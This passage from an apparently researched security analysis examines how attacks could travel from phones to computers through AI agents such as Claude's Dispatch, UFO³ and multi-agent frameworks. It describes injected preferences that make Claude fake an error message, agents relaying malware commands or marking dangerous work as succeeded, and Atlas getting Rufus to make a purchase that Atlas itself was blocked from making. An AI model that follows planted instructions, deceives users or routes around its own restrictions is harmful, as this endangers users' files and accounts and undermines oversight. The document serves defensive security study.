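| Open a folder that the user has not connected | Yes, for each folder, when Pluto Security examined the app |
| Operate an app through the screen | Yes, before each app; Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default |
| Delete a file permanently | Yes, always |
| Use other tools | Depends on the approval mode |

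Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes three approval modes. In the manual mode, the user approves actions. In the automatic mode, Claude reviews each action and blocks those it considers unsafe. The third mode skips approvals, so actions go unchecked except for a prompt before a permanent deletion.

Once the user approves an app, Claude's clicks and keystrokes in that app don't go through the checks that apply to its other tools. It is unclear whether the deletion prompt would appear if Claude deleted a file by clicking in the computer's file manager. A link that Claude clicks in an approved app can also open in a browser that the user has not approved, although Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the browser window. In March, permission for computer use in a Dispatch task expired after 30 minutes under the Claude app's settings.

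When Claude needs approval during a Dispatch task, it sends a notification to the phone. In one session, Pluto Security saw the app forward five requests for folder access to the phone. The phone showed the folder's name but little about what the agent planned to do with it. Several times the phone appeared stuck while the agent was still working on the computer. Anthropic doesn't list which approvals a user can give on the phone, but whoever holds the phone can both send a task and give any approvals the phone allows.

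### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic warns that Dispatch "creates a chain where instructions from your phone can trigger real actions" on the computer. Claude could read, move or delete files, use connected services, and control the browser and other apps. A manipulated instruction or a phishing link could cause actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. Before turning Dispatch on, users should trust every app and service in the chain, understand which files and accounts Claude can reach, and know how to disconnect it quickly.

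The advice about trust is the hardest to follow, because someone can trust an email service without trusting everyone who sends them email. For example, Anthropic suggests using Dispatch to search the user's Slack messages and email and draft a briefing. That task could meet both conditions in Anthropic's safety guidance for a successful prompt injection: Claude can read content from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that harm the user.

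Limiting Claude's access is more practical. Anthropic suggests giving it a dedicated working folder, keeping backups, blocking sensitive apps, and using manual mode for tasks that would be hard to undo. The Dispatch page has no instructions for disconnecting. Closing the desktop app or putting the computer to sleep should be enough, because Dispatch needs the app open and the computer awake. But the user may be away from the computer, since Dispatch is meant for working remotely.

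### Four ways an attack could start

Anthropic's warning covers several attacks that need different kinds of access. In the simplest, someone with a stolen or unlocked phone opens the Claude app and types a task. In March, Pluto Security found that the desktop required only a Claude login to accept remote commands, with no second form of authentication, no link to a particular device and no confirmation at the computer. The attacker would be using Dispatch as Anthropic designed it, so the message would almost certainly arrive. The possible harm can only be inferred from the user's settings, since nobody has published a test.

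Anthropic has since added stronger checks for organisations. Team and Enterprise administrators can require a verified device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions, and a verified device for controlling Claude Code remotely. Anthropic lists Dispatch only for Pro, Max and Ultra, so these controls don't appear to cover it. Verifying the device would not stop a thief who stole the verified phone, though requiring a recent sign-in might.

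An attacker could instead take over the Claude account and log in on another device. Since Pluto Security found no link between Dispatch and a particular phone, the attacker might be able to send tasks from their own phone. Pluto Security doesn't report trying this, and no one else has demonstrated it through Dispatch. Researchers at another company, Pentera, have shown that an attacker can use a taken-over account to run commands on the computer by a different route, described below.

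In a third kind of attack, the attacker controls only some text, and the user or an assistant on the phone passes it to Claude. The user might copy a long message from a stranger into Dispatch and ask Claude to deal with it. Or planted text might lead a phone agent to open the Claude app and type a task, as it could with OpenClaw's app. Either way, Claude would receive the text as the user's own message. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that Claude reads, but doesn't say whether that includes text the user sends.

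Neither version has been shown to work through Dispatch, but a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed produced a similar result on the desktop. Luz (2026) reported in *PromptFiction* that one click on a malicious link could give Claude Desktop instructions and make it act on them before the user could read them. Depending on the user's configuration, the attacker could copy private conversations or run code. The link led directly to the desktop app, with no phone involved.

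The last possibility is that a malicious file is already on the desktop. Suppose a user on a train asks Claude from their phone to summarise the documents in a desktop folder, and one of the documents contains planted instructions. The request is genuine and only starts the task. The attack takes place entirely on the computer, but the user is less likely to notice it from the train.

No one has demonstrated this attack through Dispatch either, but the evidence from related products is stronger. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* reports a warning from the security company LayerX that text in a calendar event could cause code to run on the computer through Claude's desktop extensions. In the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, text planted in a software library led Claude Code to run an attacker's code when a user asked it to check the library's security.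 Dispatch can start Claude Code sessions, so a request from a phone might trigger the same attack.

### Whether the logs identify the sending device

After any of these attacks, the owner would want to know where the command came from. In March 2026, the desktop app's logs recorded the user's messages, every tool call and the model's reasoning, but nothing about the device that had sent a message. The only platform field gave the computer's own operating system. Pluto Security could not have told from the logs whether someone had typed a strange task on the phone or at the keyboard.

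Nobody appears to have repeated this examination on a newer version of the app, so the local logs may have changed. There is indirect evidence in Anthropic's documentation for Team and Enterprise customers, who can export records of Cowork activity in a standard format called OpenTelemetry. In a June 2026 version, Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the fields in these records. They include the account, the session, the connected folders and whether someone approved an action, but not whether a prompt came from a phone or a desktop. One field identifies the installation of the app, but this is probably the computer's installation whichever device the user typed on, because the exporting program ran on the computer.

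Anthropic has since added several fields, including the approval mode and the result of the automatic safety check. It says these exports cover the Cowork tasks that Dispatch starts but not the Claude Code sessions it starts. An organisation relying on the exports would therefore miss the sessions most likely to run commands. It is unclear which organisations this affects, given the plans for which Anthropic lists Dispatch.

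Records of cloud sessions have improved slightly. Through a separate service, the Compliance API, Anthropic now labels Cowork sessions that started on the web or in the mobile app. Both get the same label, so it doesn't distinguish a phone from a browser on a computer. The label also applies to the whole session, not to each message, so if the user started a session at the desk and an intruder continued it from a phone, the label presumably wouldn't show the switch.

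Pluto Security's observation therefore probably still holds for Dispatch, but confirming it would require checking the app's logs again. Anthropic's servers receive every message and may well record the sending device, but the computer's owner can't check this from the records described here.

A log of which device sent each task would help most if an attacker took over the account, because an unfamiliar phone would stand out. If the phone were stolen, the log would help the owner tell tasks sent from it apart from those typed at the computer. It would do little against an attack in forwarded text, since it would correctly show the user's own phone.

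### Instructions in synchronised preferences

The demonstration that started from a taken-over account used Claude's personal preferences, a text field where users describe how they want Claude to behave. Claude applies these preferences in every conversation and synchronises them across all the user's devices. Avraham and Spektor (2026) show in *AI Double Agent* how an attacker who can edit this field on the web can run commands on the user's computer. They reported their findings to Anthropic in November 2025, four months before Dispatch launched.

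The two researchers, who test clients' security at Pentera, had broken into a platform that collects customers' email accounts in one place, which gave them access to thousands of real users' inboxes. They looked for services they could enter through an inbox that might also lead to the user's computer, and chose Claude. Someone who controls an inbox can get into the Claude account with a login link or a password reset. Avraham and Spektor do not say which they used, or whether the account in their demonstration was a real user's or one they had created for the test.

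They then put instructions in the preferences field, in a form that would not look suspicious at a glance. The instructions reached Claude Desktop without any action by the user. When the user next asked an ordinary question, Claude checked whether it had a tool that could run commands.

If Desktop Commander, an extension that lets Claude run commands on the computer, was already installed, Claude used it to run the attacker's command. If it wasn't, Claude answered the user's question with a false error message with instructions to install it. Once the user had installed the extension and asked Claude to try again, Claude ran the command and returned the result. The researchers also had Claude collect new commands from their server during later conversations, so they could change what Claude did without editing the preferences again.

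This demonstrates the attack from the preferences field to a command on the computer. Avraham and Spektor don't report a success rate or name the model, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the attack is. They claim that most people would follow the false error message, but they didn't test this on users. They say that when the extension was already installed, the user only had to send a message. They don't mention the extension's approval settings, so the result may depend on the user having allowed it to run commands without asking.

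Unlike most prompt injections in this field, which hide instructions in a document or a web page, this attack put them where Claude expects to find the user's wishes. Claude had no obvious way to tell that someone else had written them. Developers' figures for resistance to injection mostly concern text from outsiders, so they are a poor guide here. A model could still become suspicious, since users rarely ask an assistant to show them false error messages.

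Anthropic replied that the attack was outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. Preferences, skills and MCP connectors can run code through Claude Desktop by design, so Anthropic considered the result "expected functionality rather than a security vulnerability". It added that it already planned improvements in line with the researchers' recommendations, but Avraham and Spektor do not report whether it has made them.

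The reply makes sense if the account is the security boundary, because the attackers had already crossed it. This would also explain why Anthropic fixed the flaw that Luz reported, in which an outsider needed only a click. But the reply has the same weakness as the OpenClaw maintainers' reply about trusted nodes. A user might expect that someone with their Claude password could read their conversations, but not that they could run commands on their computer. If Claude Desktop asked for confirmation at the computer before applying preferences changed elsewhere, the user would have a chance to notice the change.

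The researchers also claim that Cowork makes the attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to look for an extension or trick the user into installing one. This claim is untested and only partly convincing. Cowork can run commands without an extension, but it does so in a virtual machine or, for most new tasks, on Anthropic's servers. The attacker could reach the folders the user had connected, which may be harmful enough. To run a command directly on the computer, the attacker would probably still need a suitable extension or computer use.

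The attack did not involve a phone, but it could start on one. Anyone holding an unlocked phone that is logged in to Claude's website could change the preferences there, and planted text might lead a phone agent to do the same. Both are inferences from how the settings synchronise. A task sent through Dispatch would appear in the conversation, but a changed preference could keep affecting Claude on the desktop after the owner recovered the phone, until someone checked the settings.

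## When one agent takes its task from another

With Dispatch, a person writes a task on a phone and an agent on the computer carries it out. In some other systems, an agent called an orchestrator writes the tasks by splitting a request into parts, which it assigns to other agents. These agents may run on different devices, and the one on the computer might never see the user's words. Researchers have shown that an attacker can use one agent to make another run malicious code, but the agents in those experiments shared a machine.

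### How UFO³ divides a request

UFO³ is an orchestrator from Microsoft researchers for agents on several computers (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2025). In one example, the user asks it to collect warnings and errors from Linux servers, add them to a spreadsheet and email the report to an engineer. Its model reads the request and a profile of each device, then writes a plan with five tasks. Three servers collect their logs at the same time, then a Windows PC fills in the spreadsheet and sends the email.

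Each task has a description in ordinary language, some tips, a device, a status and a list of the tasks it must wait for. Together they form a directed acyclic graph, a network of dependencies without loops. (In a loop, tasks would wait for each other forever.)

The orchestrator sends the description to the device, where another agent works out the details. On Linux, a model proposes a shell command, the agent's program runs it, and the model uses the output to choose the next command. The program does not limit which commands the model may choose. On Windows, the agent operates apps through the screen or through their own programming interfaces.

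When a task succeeds or fails, the device reports the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's model then reviews the user's request, the device profiles and the current plan, and it can add, remove or rewrite tasks that have not started. In the team's tests, it changed existing tasks an average of 5.2 times per request and added an average of 0.4 new ones. Most of the changes added results from finished tasks to later ones, so that an agent writing a report, for example, had the logs it needed.

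### What Microsoft tested

The researchers gave UFO³ 55 tasks on a Windows PC and four Linux computers, using a version of GPT-5 throughout. UFO³ completed 70.9% of the tasks, according to the people who had proposed them, and 83.3% of the individual steps, according to a model that read the logs. Because some steps ran in parallel, the work took 31% less time than if they had run one after another.

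Zhang, Li and colleagues did not include a phone in their tests. They list an Android agent among the three they had built, but elsewhere in the paper they say the prototype covers only Windows and Linux. Their results are therefore evidence about orchestration between computers, and applying them to a phone is an inference.

The safeguards they describe mostly keep the plan consistent. Each task runs on one device at a time, the plan can't contain a loop, and the model can't change a task that is running or finished. They also wrote a formal model of the orchestrator and used a program to check 7,168 of its possible states. But for this check they replaced the test for loops with one that always passes and the editing step with one that changes nothing, so it could not have revealed a bad edit.

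None of these rules checks a new task against what the user asked for, so an attacker's task could satisfy all of them. A person can follow the plan in a web interface and read detailed logs afterwards. The researchers leave sandboxes for individual tasks and better ways to detect unreliable devices to future work.

The researchers also disconnected devices to test how UFO³ handles failures. It retried the affected tasks, continued with the remaining devices where it could, and reported the failure when none were left. A disconnected device is easier to handle than one that returns a false result, because the orchestrator can detect the lost connection. The researchers acknowledge that an incorrect result can spread through the plan and make the whole request fail, but they treat this as a reliability problem and do not consider an attacker who causes it deliberately.

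### Where a false result would enter the plan

The following is an analysis of UFO³'s design, not a reported attack. Suppose a phone has joined the system, and the user asks UFO³ to find out which document Alice wants and send it to her from the PC. The phone agent reads the conversation with Alice and reports what it found. The task on the PC waits for this result.

If the conversation contains planted text, the phone agent might include some of it in its report. The orchestrator's model might then copy that text into the description of the PC's task. The desktop agent would receive it as part of its assignment, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. On the phone, the program could have labelled the text as something the agent had read, but on the PC it would be labelled as an instruction.

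The rule against changing a running task would not help, because the PC's task could not start until the phone had reported. The orchestrator's model might detect that the text was unrelated to the request, since it receives the request each time it revises the plan. But it revises descriptions so often that a person watching the web interface could easily miss a harmful change.

Planted text could also lead the model to add a task. The tool for adding tasks accepts any connected device, so the new task could go to a server that the user's request did not involve. An added task would be easier to notice than a changed description, because UFO³ rarely adds tasks.

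An attacker who had taken over a device could make it report a false result without having to mislead its agent. The attacker could also exaggerate the device's abilities, because each device supplies part of its own profile and the orchestrator uses these profiles to assign tasks. The OpenClaw flaw similarly let a device misreport its platform.

In one of the team's demonstrations, content became a task without any deception. The user asked UFO³ to use the Linux servers to complete all the tasks listed in a spreadsheet on the Windows PC. The Windows agent read the list, and the orchestrator sent the entries to the servers as tasks. Anyone able to edit that spreadsheet could presumably choose what the servers did. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would do little to prevent this, since the user had asked the system to follow them.

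In the example with Alice, three things have to go wrong, and the chance of success is

The probability that the attack succeeds is the product of three probabilities: that the phone agent reports the text, that the orchestrator passes it on if it is reported, and that the desktop agent acts on it if it is passed on.

Each experiment described below covers part of such a chain. The experiments used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so multiplying their success rates would not give a meaningful estimate for UFO³.

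### Whether models obey other agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested how 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others respond when another agent asks them to run malware. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier. The target was a Linux virtual machine, and an attack counted as successful if the malware ran and connected to the attacker's machine.

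The researchers delivered the command in three ways. When they put it in the user's prompt, 17 of the 18 models ran it. When they hid it in a document that the agent looked up to answer an ordinary question, 15 did. In the last test, one agent read the document but had no command line, so it asked a second agent to run the command. All 18 models ran it. In the tests with a document, the user still received a correct answer and had no sign that anything was wrong.

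The team tried six prompts up to three times each, and these figures count a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. The most effective prompt had a success rate of 100% through another agent and 78% through a document.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the command in the document but ran it when an agent requested it. The tests also differed in other ways. In the document, the command came with aggressive wording that told the model to ignore what it knew, which might have aroused suspicion. The second agent received only the command, and its sole job was to execute what the first agent sent.

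To measure trust in other agents specifically, the team would have needed to send the same bare command from a user to an agent with the same job. Without that comparison, the results show only that passing a command through an agent can remove the warning signs, which may be enough for an attack to succeed.

Passing an attack through another agent can also remove it. In another test, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. They added the malicious command after the address, using the same kind of command injection as in the Android tool servers. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all passed the whole text to the tool when it came from the user or a document. When it came through another agent, all three extracted only the address, so the attack failed.

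The attack worked on all three again when the second agent had a file-search tool with an option to run commands. Evidently the attacker's text is more likely to get through if it looks like something the second agent needs. In UFO³, the orchestrator might drop a strange addition to a device name but keep a command that appears to be the point of the task.

### A false error that becomes a task

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies attacks on the reports that agents send each other. The paper tests AutoGen and Crew AI, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, and MetaGPT, whose Android component had the shell flaw described earlier.

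In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. One agent opens the file and reads, in what looks like an error message, that the file must be run before anyone can view it. The agent reports this to the orchestrator as the result of its task. To complete the user's request, the orchestrator asks an agent that can run code to run the file.

The first agent doesn't need to run anything, and the second receives its instruction from an orchestrator it has good reason to obey. Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as confused deputies that launder the attacker's request. The orchestrator adapts to errors, which makes it both useful and vulnerable.

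In the main experiment, the user asked for a web page, which led the system to download and run a file. The researchers tested two versions of the request with three kinds of false error, running each combination ten times. The table gives success rates for each model, followed by two baselines, one using older prompt-injection wording and one in which the user asked directly for the malicious action.

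| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

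The researchers report averages of 45% to 64% per system for these results, but the averages don't match the figures for individual models. They give 58% for AutoGen with a fixed order of agents, where no model scored below 60%. Simple averages of the figures in the table range from 49% to 77%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence that an attack's route affects whether it succeeds. When the user asked for the malicious code directly, GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright 72% of the time. In the attack with false errors, systems using the same model ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials. The high success rates for direct requests come mostly from the Gemini models, which accounted for 61 of the 67 successes.

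The comparison with prompt injection is less convincing. Triedman and colleagues treat their attack as new, but a fake error in a web page that leads a model to act for an attacker is still an indirect prompt injection in the broader sense. The older injections that failed used three known templates, so the result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models resist familiar phrasing better than new phrasing.

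The attack also worked without an orchestrator, when the agents took turns in a fixed order. When there is an orchestrator, the choice of model can affect the success rate. In Crew AI, the web attack succeeded 62% of the time when GPT-4o directed the system and did all the other work, but 17% of the time when GPT-4o-mini directed it. The researchers suggest that more capable orchestrators complete multi-step attacks more reliably. Du and colleagues similarly found that M3A's difficulty with long tasks protected it.

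A refusal by one agent did not always stop the system. In one AutoGen trial, the agent that writes code refused to write malicious code. The agent that reads files then wrote it instead, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI trials, an agent recognised the danger and wrote a warning into the code but told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

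These trials are most relevant to UFO³, whose orchestrator also decides what to do next from the results that agents report. So a device agent that notices an attack can help only if its report makes the danger clear. A status of "completed" with a warning buried in the output might not be enough.

### What a computer agent does with text on its own screen

An attacker might also use the phone only to direct the desktop agent to a web page or an email, and put the harmful instruction there. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents respond to such instructions, using 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user sets an ordinary task, and the page displays an instruction to do something else, such as sending out a private file or deleting one. A person watching the screen would normally notice the instruction.

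The agents with full computer access ran on Anthropic's computer-use software in an isolated container. The researchers tested these agents with only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rates are averages over three runs.

| Imitation site | How the instruction appeared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2% | 36.7% |
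| BBC News | Pop-up | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | Email | 44.9% | 37.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newer model but much easier to mislead with pop-ups. Both models were more vulnerable to messages and emails, the kind of content a phone would most naturally pass to a computer. Adding a warning to the models' standing instructions made no consistent difference.

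On most sites, attacks succeeded more often against agents that could use only a browser, in up to 100% of cases. The researchers attribute the gap to defences in Anthropic's software. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Messenger, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less often when it ran in the browser-only agent (16.7% of cases). The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases.

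A smaller experiment may be more relevant to tasks that come from other agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the browser agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues argue that sending something seems more plausible when the task already involves sending. An orchestrator could make planted text seem plausible in the same way by placing it next to the genuine instructions in a task description. VPI-Bench did not test text delivered this way.

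These three studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current products. Developers' 2026 figures cover planted text, so they don't establish how newer models respond to a harmful task from another agent in the same system.

### When Atlas asked Amazon's assistant to buy

A more recent test involved two commercial agents from different companies. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity presented tests of OpenAI's Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers got Atlas to add a delivery address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the shopping cart. OpenAI's safety measures stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the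 tablet, and Rufus did.

No one had to plant instructions or otherwise manipulate Rufus. It presumably treated the request as the customer's because Atlas was working in the customer's account. OpenAI's restriction applied to Atlas pressing the button, but Amazon had no corresponding restriction on Rufus accepting a request typed by another agent. OpenClaw's gateway had a similar flaw, which let a paired device start an agent run with more authority than the device had.

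Gulf News gives no success rate and does not say whether Zenity directed Atlas through planted text or by asking it openly. The case therefore shows that one agent can get around its own restriction by asking another, but not how easily an outsider could make it do so.

A separate Zenity test did begin with planted text. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden instructions on the page led it to open the user's WhatsApp account in the browser and send every contact a message asking them to sign up too. If a recipient had a phone agent reading their messages, the text could reach that agent, though this last step is an inference.

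Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, so the tests may not reflect how Atlas behaved in August. OpenAI replied that it had since strengthened Atlas against prompt injection and extended the protections to browsing in the ChatGPT app. It had already announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August. Resistance to planted text would not by itself prevent what happened with Rufus. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to treat asking another agent to buy something as a purchase, or Amazon would need to have the customer confirm the order.

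### From one machine to two devices

Lupinacci and Triedman and their colleagues ran their experiments on single machines, but the models would probably behave the same way across two. A model reads a request as text in its prompt, and the text can look the same whether it comes from a program on the same computer or over a network. If a model runs a command because another agent asked for it, moving that agent to a phone is unlikely to make the model more cautious, unless the program labels the request as coming from a less trusted device. Defences that track where text came from are meant to provide that information.

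The success rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on what the first agent reports, how an orchestrator rewrites it and what tools the second agent has. A phone agent that reports only a date or a document's name leaves little room for an attacker's command. The connection between the devices can also reject a message, which could not happen between two agents in the same program.

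Running the agents on two devices also changes the possible harm. When they share a machine, a container around all of them can protect everything outside it. But a container around the phone agent's program would not stop its report from reaching the computer, because reporting is the agent's job. The computer might hold files and accounts that were never on the phone.

The Rufus test is closer to the two-device arrangement, because separate companies ran the agents under separate rules. A phone agent that refuses to delete the user's files might still ask a desktop agent to delete them. If the approval request then goes to the phone, as with Dispatch, the phone agent, rather than a person, might tap the approval button.

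## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only one published attack, by Zhang and colleagues against AppAgent, has gone all the way from a phone to a command on a computer. For the other arrangements, researchers have tested only single steps or published no tests. The table compares the main cases.

| | AppAgent on a controlling PC | Android tool servers such as adb-mcp | OpenClaw gateway (CVE-2026-41378) | Claude's Dispatch | UFO³ |
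|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Malicious app on the phone | Text that the desktop agent reads | Paired node under the attacker's control | Task sent from the phone | False result from a device |
| Channel between machines | ADB | ADB | Node's connection to the gateway | Anthropic's servers | Orchestrator's connections to its devices |
| Kind of hop | Command injection | Command injection | Request accepted under a valid credential | Request accepted under the user's login | Text passed between agents |
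| Authority on the computer | User's account | Usually the user's account | Gateway agent's tools, including its shell | Folders, services and apps the user has allowed | Shell on Linux, apps on Windows |
| Preconditions | Storage permission for the app, debugging on, agent in use | Vulnerable server, debugging on, model puts the text in the wrong field | Version before 2026.3.31 | Access to the phone or account, or text the user forwards; computer awake | Phone added to the system, planted text survives the report and the new plan |
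| Strength of evidence | Full chain worked, no success rate | Server flaw shown, full chain inferred | Excess tool access confirmed, command on the gateway inferred | No published attack | Inferred from the design; similar attacks worked on single machines |
| State of the repair | None announced | adb-mcp fixed in source code only; patches exist for two similar servers | Fixed | Works as designed | None announced |

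The attack by Avraham and Spektor is not in the table because it used Claude's synchronised preferences instead of Dispatch and involved no phone.

In all these cases, the attacker uses authority that the computer's owner has already given to a program or an agent, and doesn't need a flaw in the computer's operating system. The cases differ much more in what the attacker needs at the start, and the attacks that are easiest to start seem to depend most on the model making mistakes. A stranger's message might be enough to start an attack on adb-mcp, but the model would have to make an odder mistake than it did in AppAgent. An attacker with an OpenClaw node, however, could send the agent a task directly. With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence.

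CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact of both the adb-mcp flaw and the OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-41378, as total. It judged that an attack on adb-mcp could be automated (MITRE's record for adb-mcp) but that one on OpenClaw could not (GCVE's *CVE-2026-41378*, 2026). The automation rating for adb-mcp probably doesn't take the model into account. An attacker's program can send the server a malicious device name every time, but it can't make a model send one every time.

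### What a repair can remove

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes command injection to a program's failure to separate commands from arguments, and prompt injection to a similar failure to separate instructions from other input. But a shell is deterministic, whereas a model may respond differently to the same text.

A developer can therefore remove a shell flaw completely, whatever the model does, and confirm the repair with an ordinary test, as sebastiondev did for MetaGPT. Getting repairs to the users of AppAgent and adb-mcp has been harder.

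Developers can also add a missing permission check with ordinary code, but it is harder to know when the work is finished. They have to decide what each device may do, then enforce that decision everywhere a message can arrive. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed CVE-2026-41378 in March 2026, but until May a node could still gain excess authority by forging the result of a command. OSV's *CVE-2026-53816* (2026) scores this later flaw 8.6 under CVSS 4.0, close to the 8.7 for the flaw fixed in March. Corgea notes that the later flaw did not let a caller without credentials reach the gateway, so the pairing requirement still held.

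Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as the OpenClaw gateway, by adding the check it lacks. No comparable repair exists for a model that obeys text it was only meant to read. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that developers can only make a successful attack less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

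He compares this with the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The shell flaws in phone agents could become rare too, because programmers already know how to fix them. For prompt injection, a low enough success rate might be acceptable for many uses, though how low depends partly on how many times an attacker can try.

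### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an attacker plants text on a phone to reach a desktop agent. All the probabilities in this example are invented. The phone agent follows the text with probability 0.5. If it does, it passes the instruction on in a form that still works with probability 0.4. If the instruction arrives, the desktop agent carries it out with probability 0.9. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

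0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18%.

If the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

Suppose a barrier between the devices cuts the middle probability from 0.4 to 0.01. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only about 4%. The text still misleads the phone agent half the time, so it could do harm on the phone.

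The barrier raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for a better than even chance of success from four to 154, but it would not stop a very persistent attacker. A repair that reduces one of the three probabilities to zero would stop any number of attempts, though only on that route. Removing a shell flaw is therefore better than filtering out most of the text that could exploit it.

### Why real attempts are not independent

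The calculation for ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. But attempts against the same user usually face the same model, settings and apps. In the extreme case, an attack might always work on 18% of users' systems and never on the rest. The chance of success against a randomly chosen user would then be 18%, whether the attacker tried once or ten times.

VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards show how much this can matter. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% by the tenth, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Presumably some attacks failed nearly every time and others succeeded within a few attempts.

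Attackers can also learn from failure and revise their text, as MobileProbe did. An attempt can change the phone, for example by leaving open a settings page that makes the next attempt easier.

However, a failed attempt may expose the attacker. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their methods, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. In the Alice example, a strange message might prompt her to call the user, who could then stop using the agent. The chance of success over ten attempts could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives.

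### Why figures from different studies cannot be multiplied

MobileProbe succeeded against phone agents in about 85% of cases, and the command trials by Zhang and colleagues opened Calculator on the PC every time on four frameworks. Replacing the invented numbers with these measured rates and multiplying them would give a success rate of about 85% for an attack from the phone's screen to the PC, but no experiment supports that figure.

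The two studies used different agents and models, and many of MobileProbe's successes were taps on a fake dialog, which don't indicate whether an agent would type a command. If the Calculator trials also required the model to follow text on the screen, the multiplication would count that step twice.

Some published figures don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. Lupinacci and colleagues reported that 18 out of 18 models gave way at least once to requests from another agent, so a single attempt could fail much more often than this figure suggests.

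Each probability in the example depends on the previous step having succeeded, which would be a problem even if the studies were perfectly comparable. The text that works best on a phone agent might be long and urgent, and an orchestrator might shorten it and remove the urgency when it writes the next task. Lupinacci and colleagues saw something similar when an agent passed on a network address but dropped the command attached to it. Researchers would miss such changes if they tested the second step with text they had chosen themselves.

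To estimate the risk for a particular system, researchers would have to run the whole attack many times and record where each attempt stopped. Du and colleagues did this for attacks within a phone, but nobody has published an equivalent study of attacks that continue to a computer.

### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, a series of stages at which defenders might stop it. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to what they call promptware: text, images or audio that exploit an application's language model to carry out malicious actions. They divide such attacks into seven stages:

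1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the instructions get the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out what files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the model new instructions over time.
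6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attack achieves its purpose, such as stealing data or running code.

An attack can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues catalogued 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and none included more than five of the seven stages.

Lateral movement appears in 11 of the 36 cases: none of the three from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The researchers chose prominent cases, so the increase may partly reflect what security researchers found worth publishing. It doesn't measure how often criminals use the technique.

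The count also depends on judgement. Two entries describe attacks in which a web page led Claude's computer-use software to run code. Brodt and colleagues list lateral movement for the December 2025 attack but not for the October 2024 one, and they do not explain the difference.

The catalogue distinguishes movement within a device from movement between devices or users. In the Morris II experiment of March 2024, for example, planted instructions made an email assistant copy those instructions into outgoing messages, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. If one person's assistant ran on a phone and another's on a computer, such a worm could presumably spread between them. But the catalogue does not record the devices involved, and none of its entries is clearly an attack that went from a phone to a computer.

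In the case that most clearly involves a phone, the attack stayed on the phone. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user later thanked Gemini, it opened Zoom on the user's Android phone and began streaming video of them. Brodt and colleagues count this as lateral movement because the attack passed from the assistant to another app.

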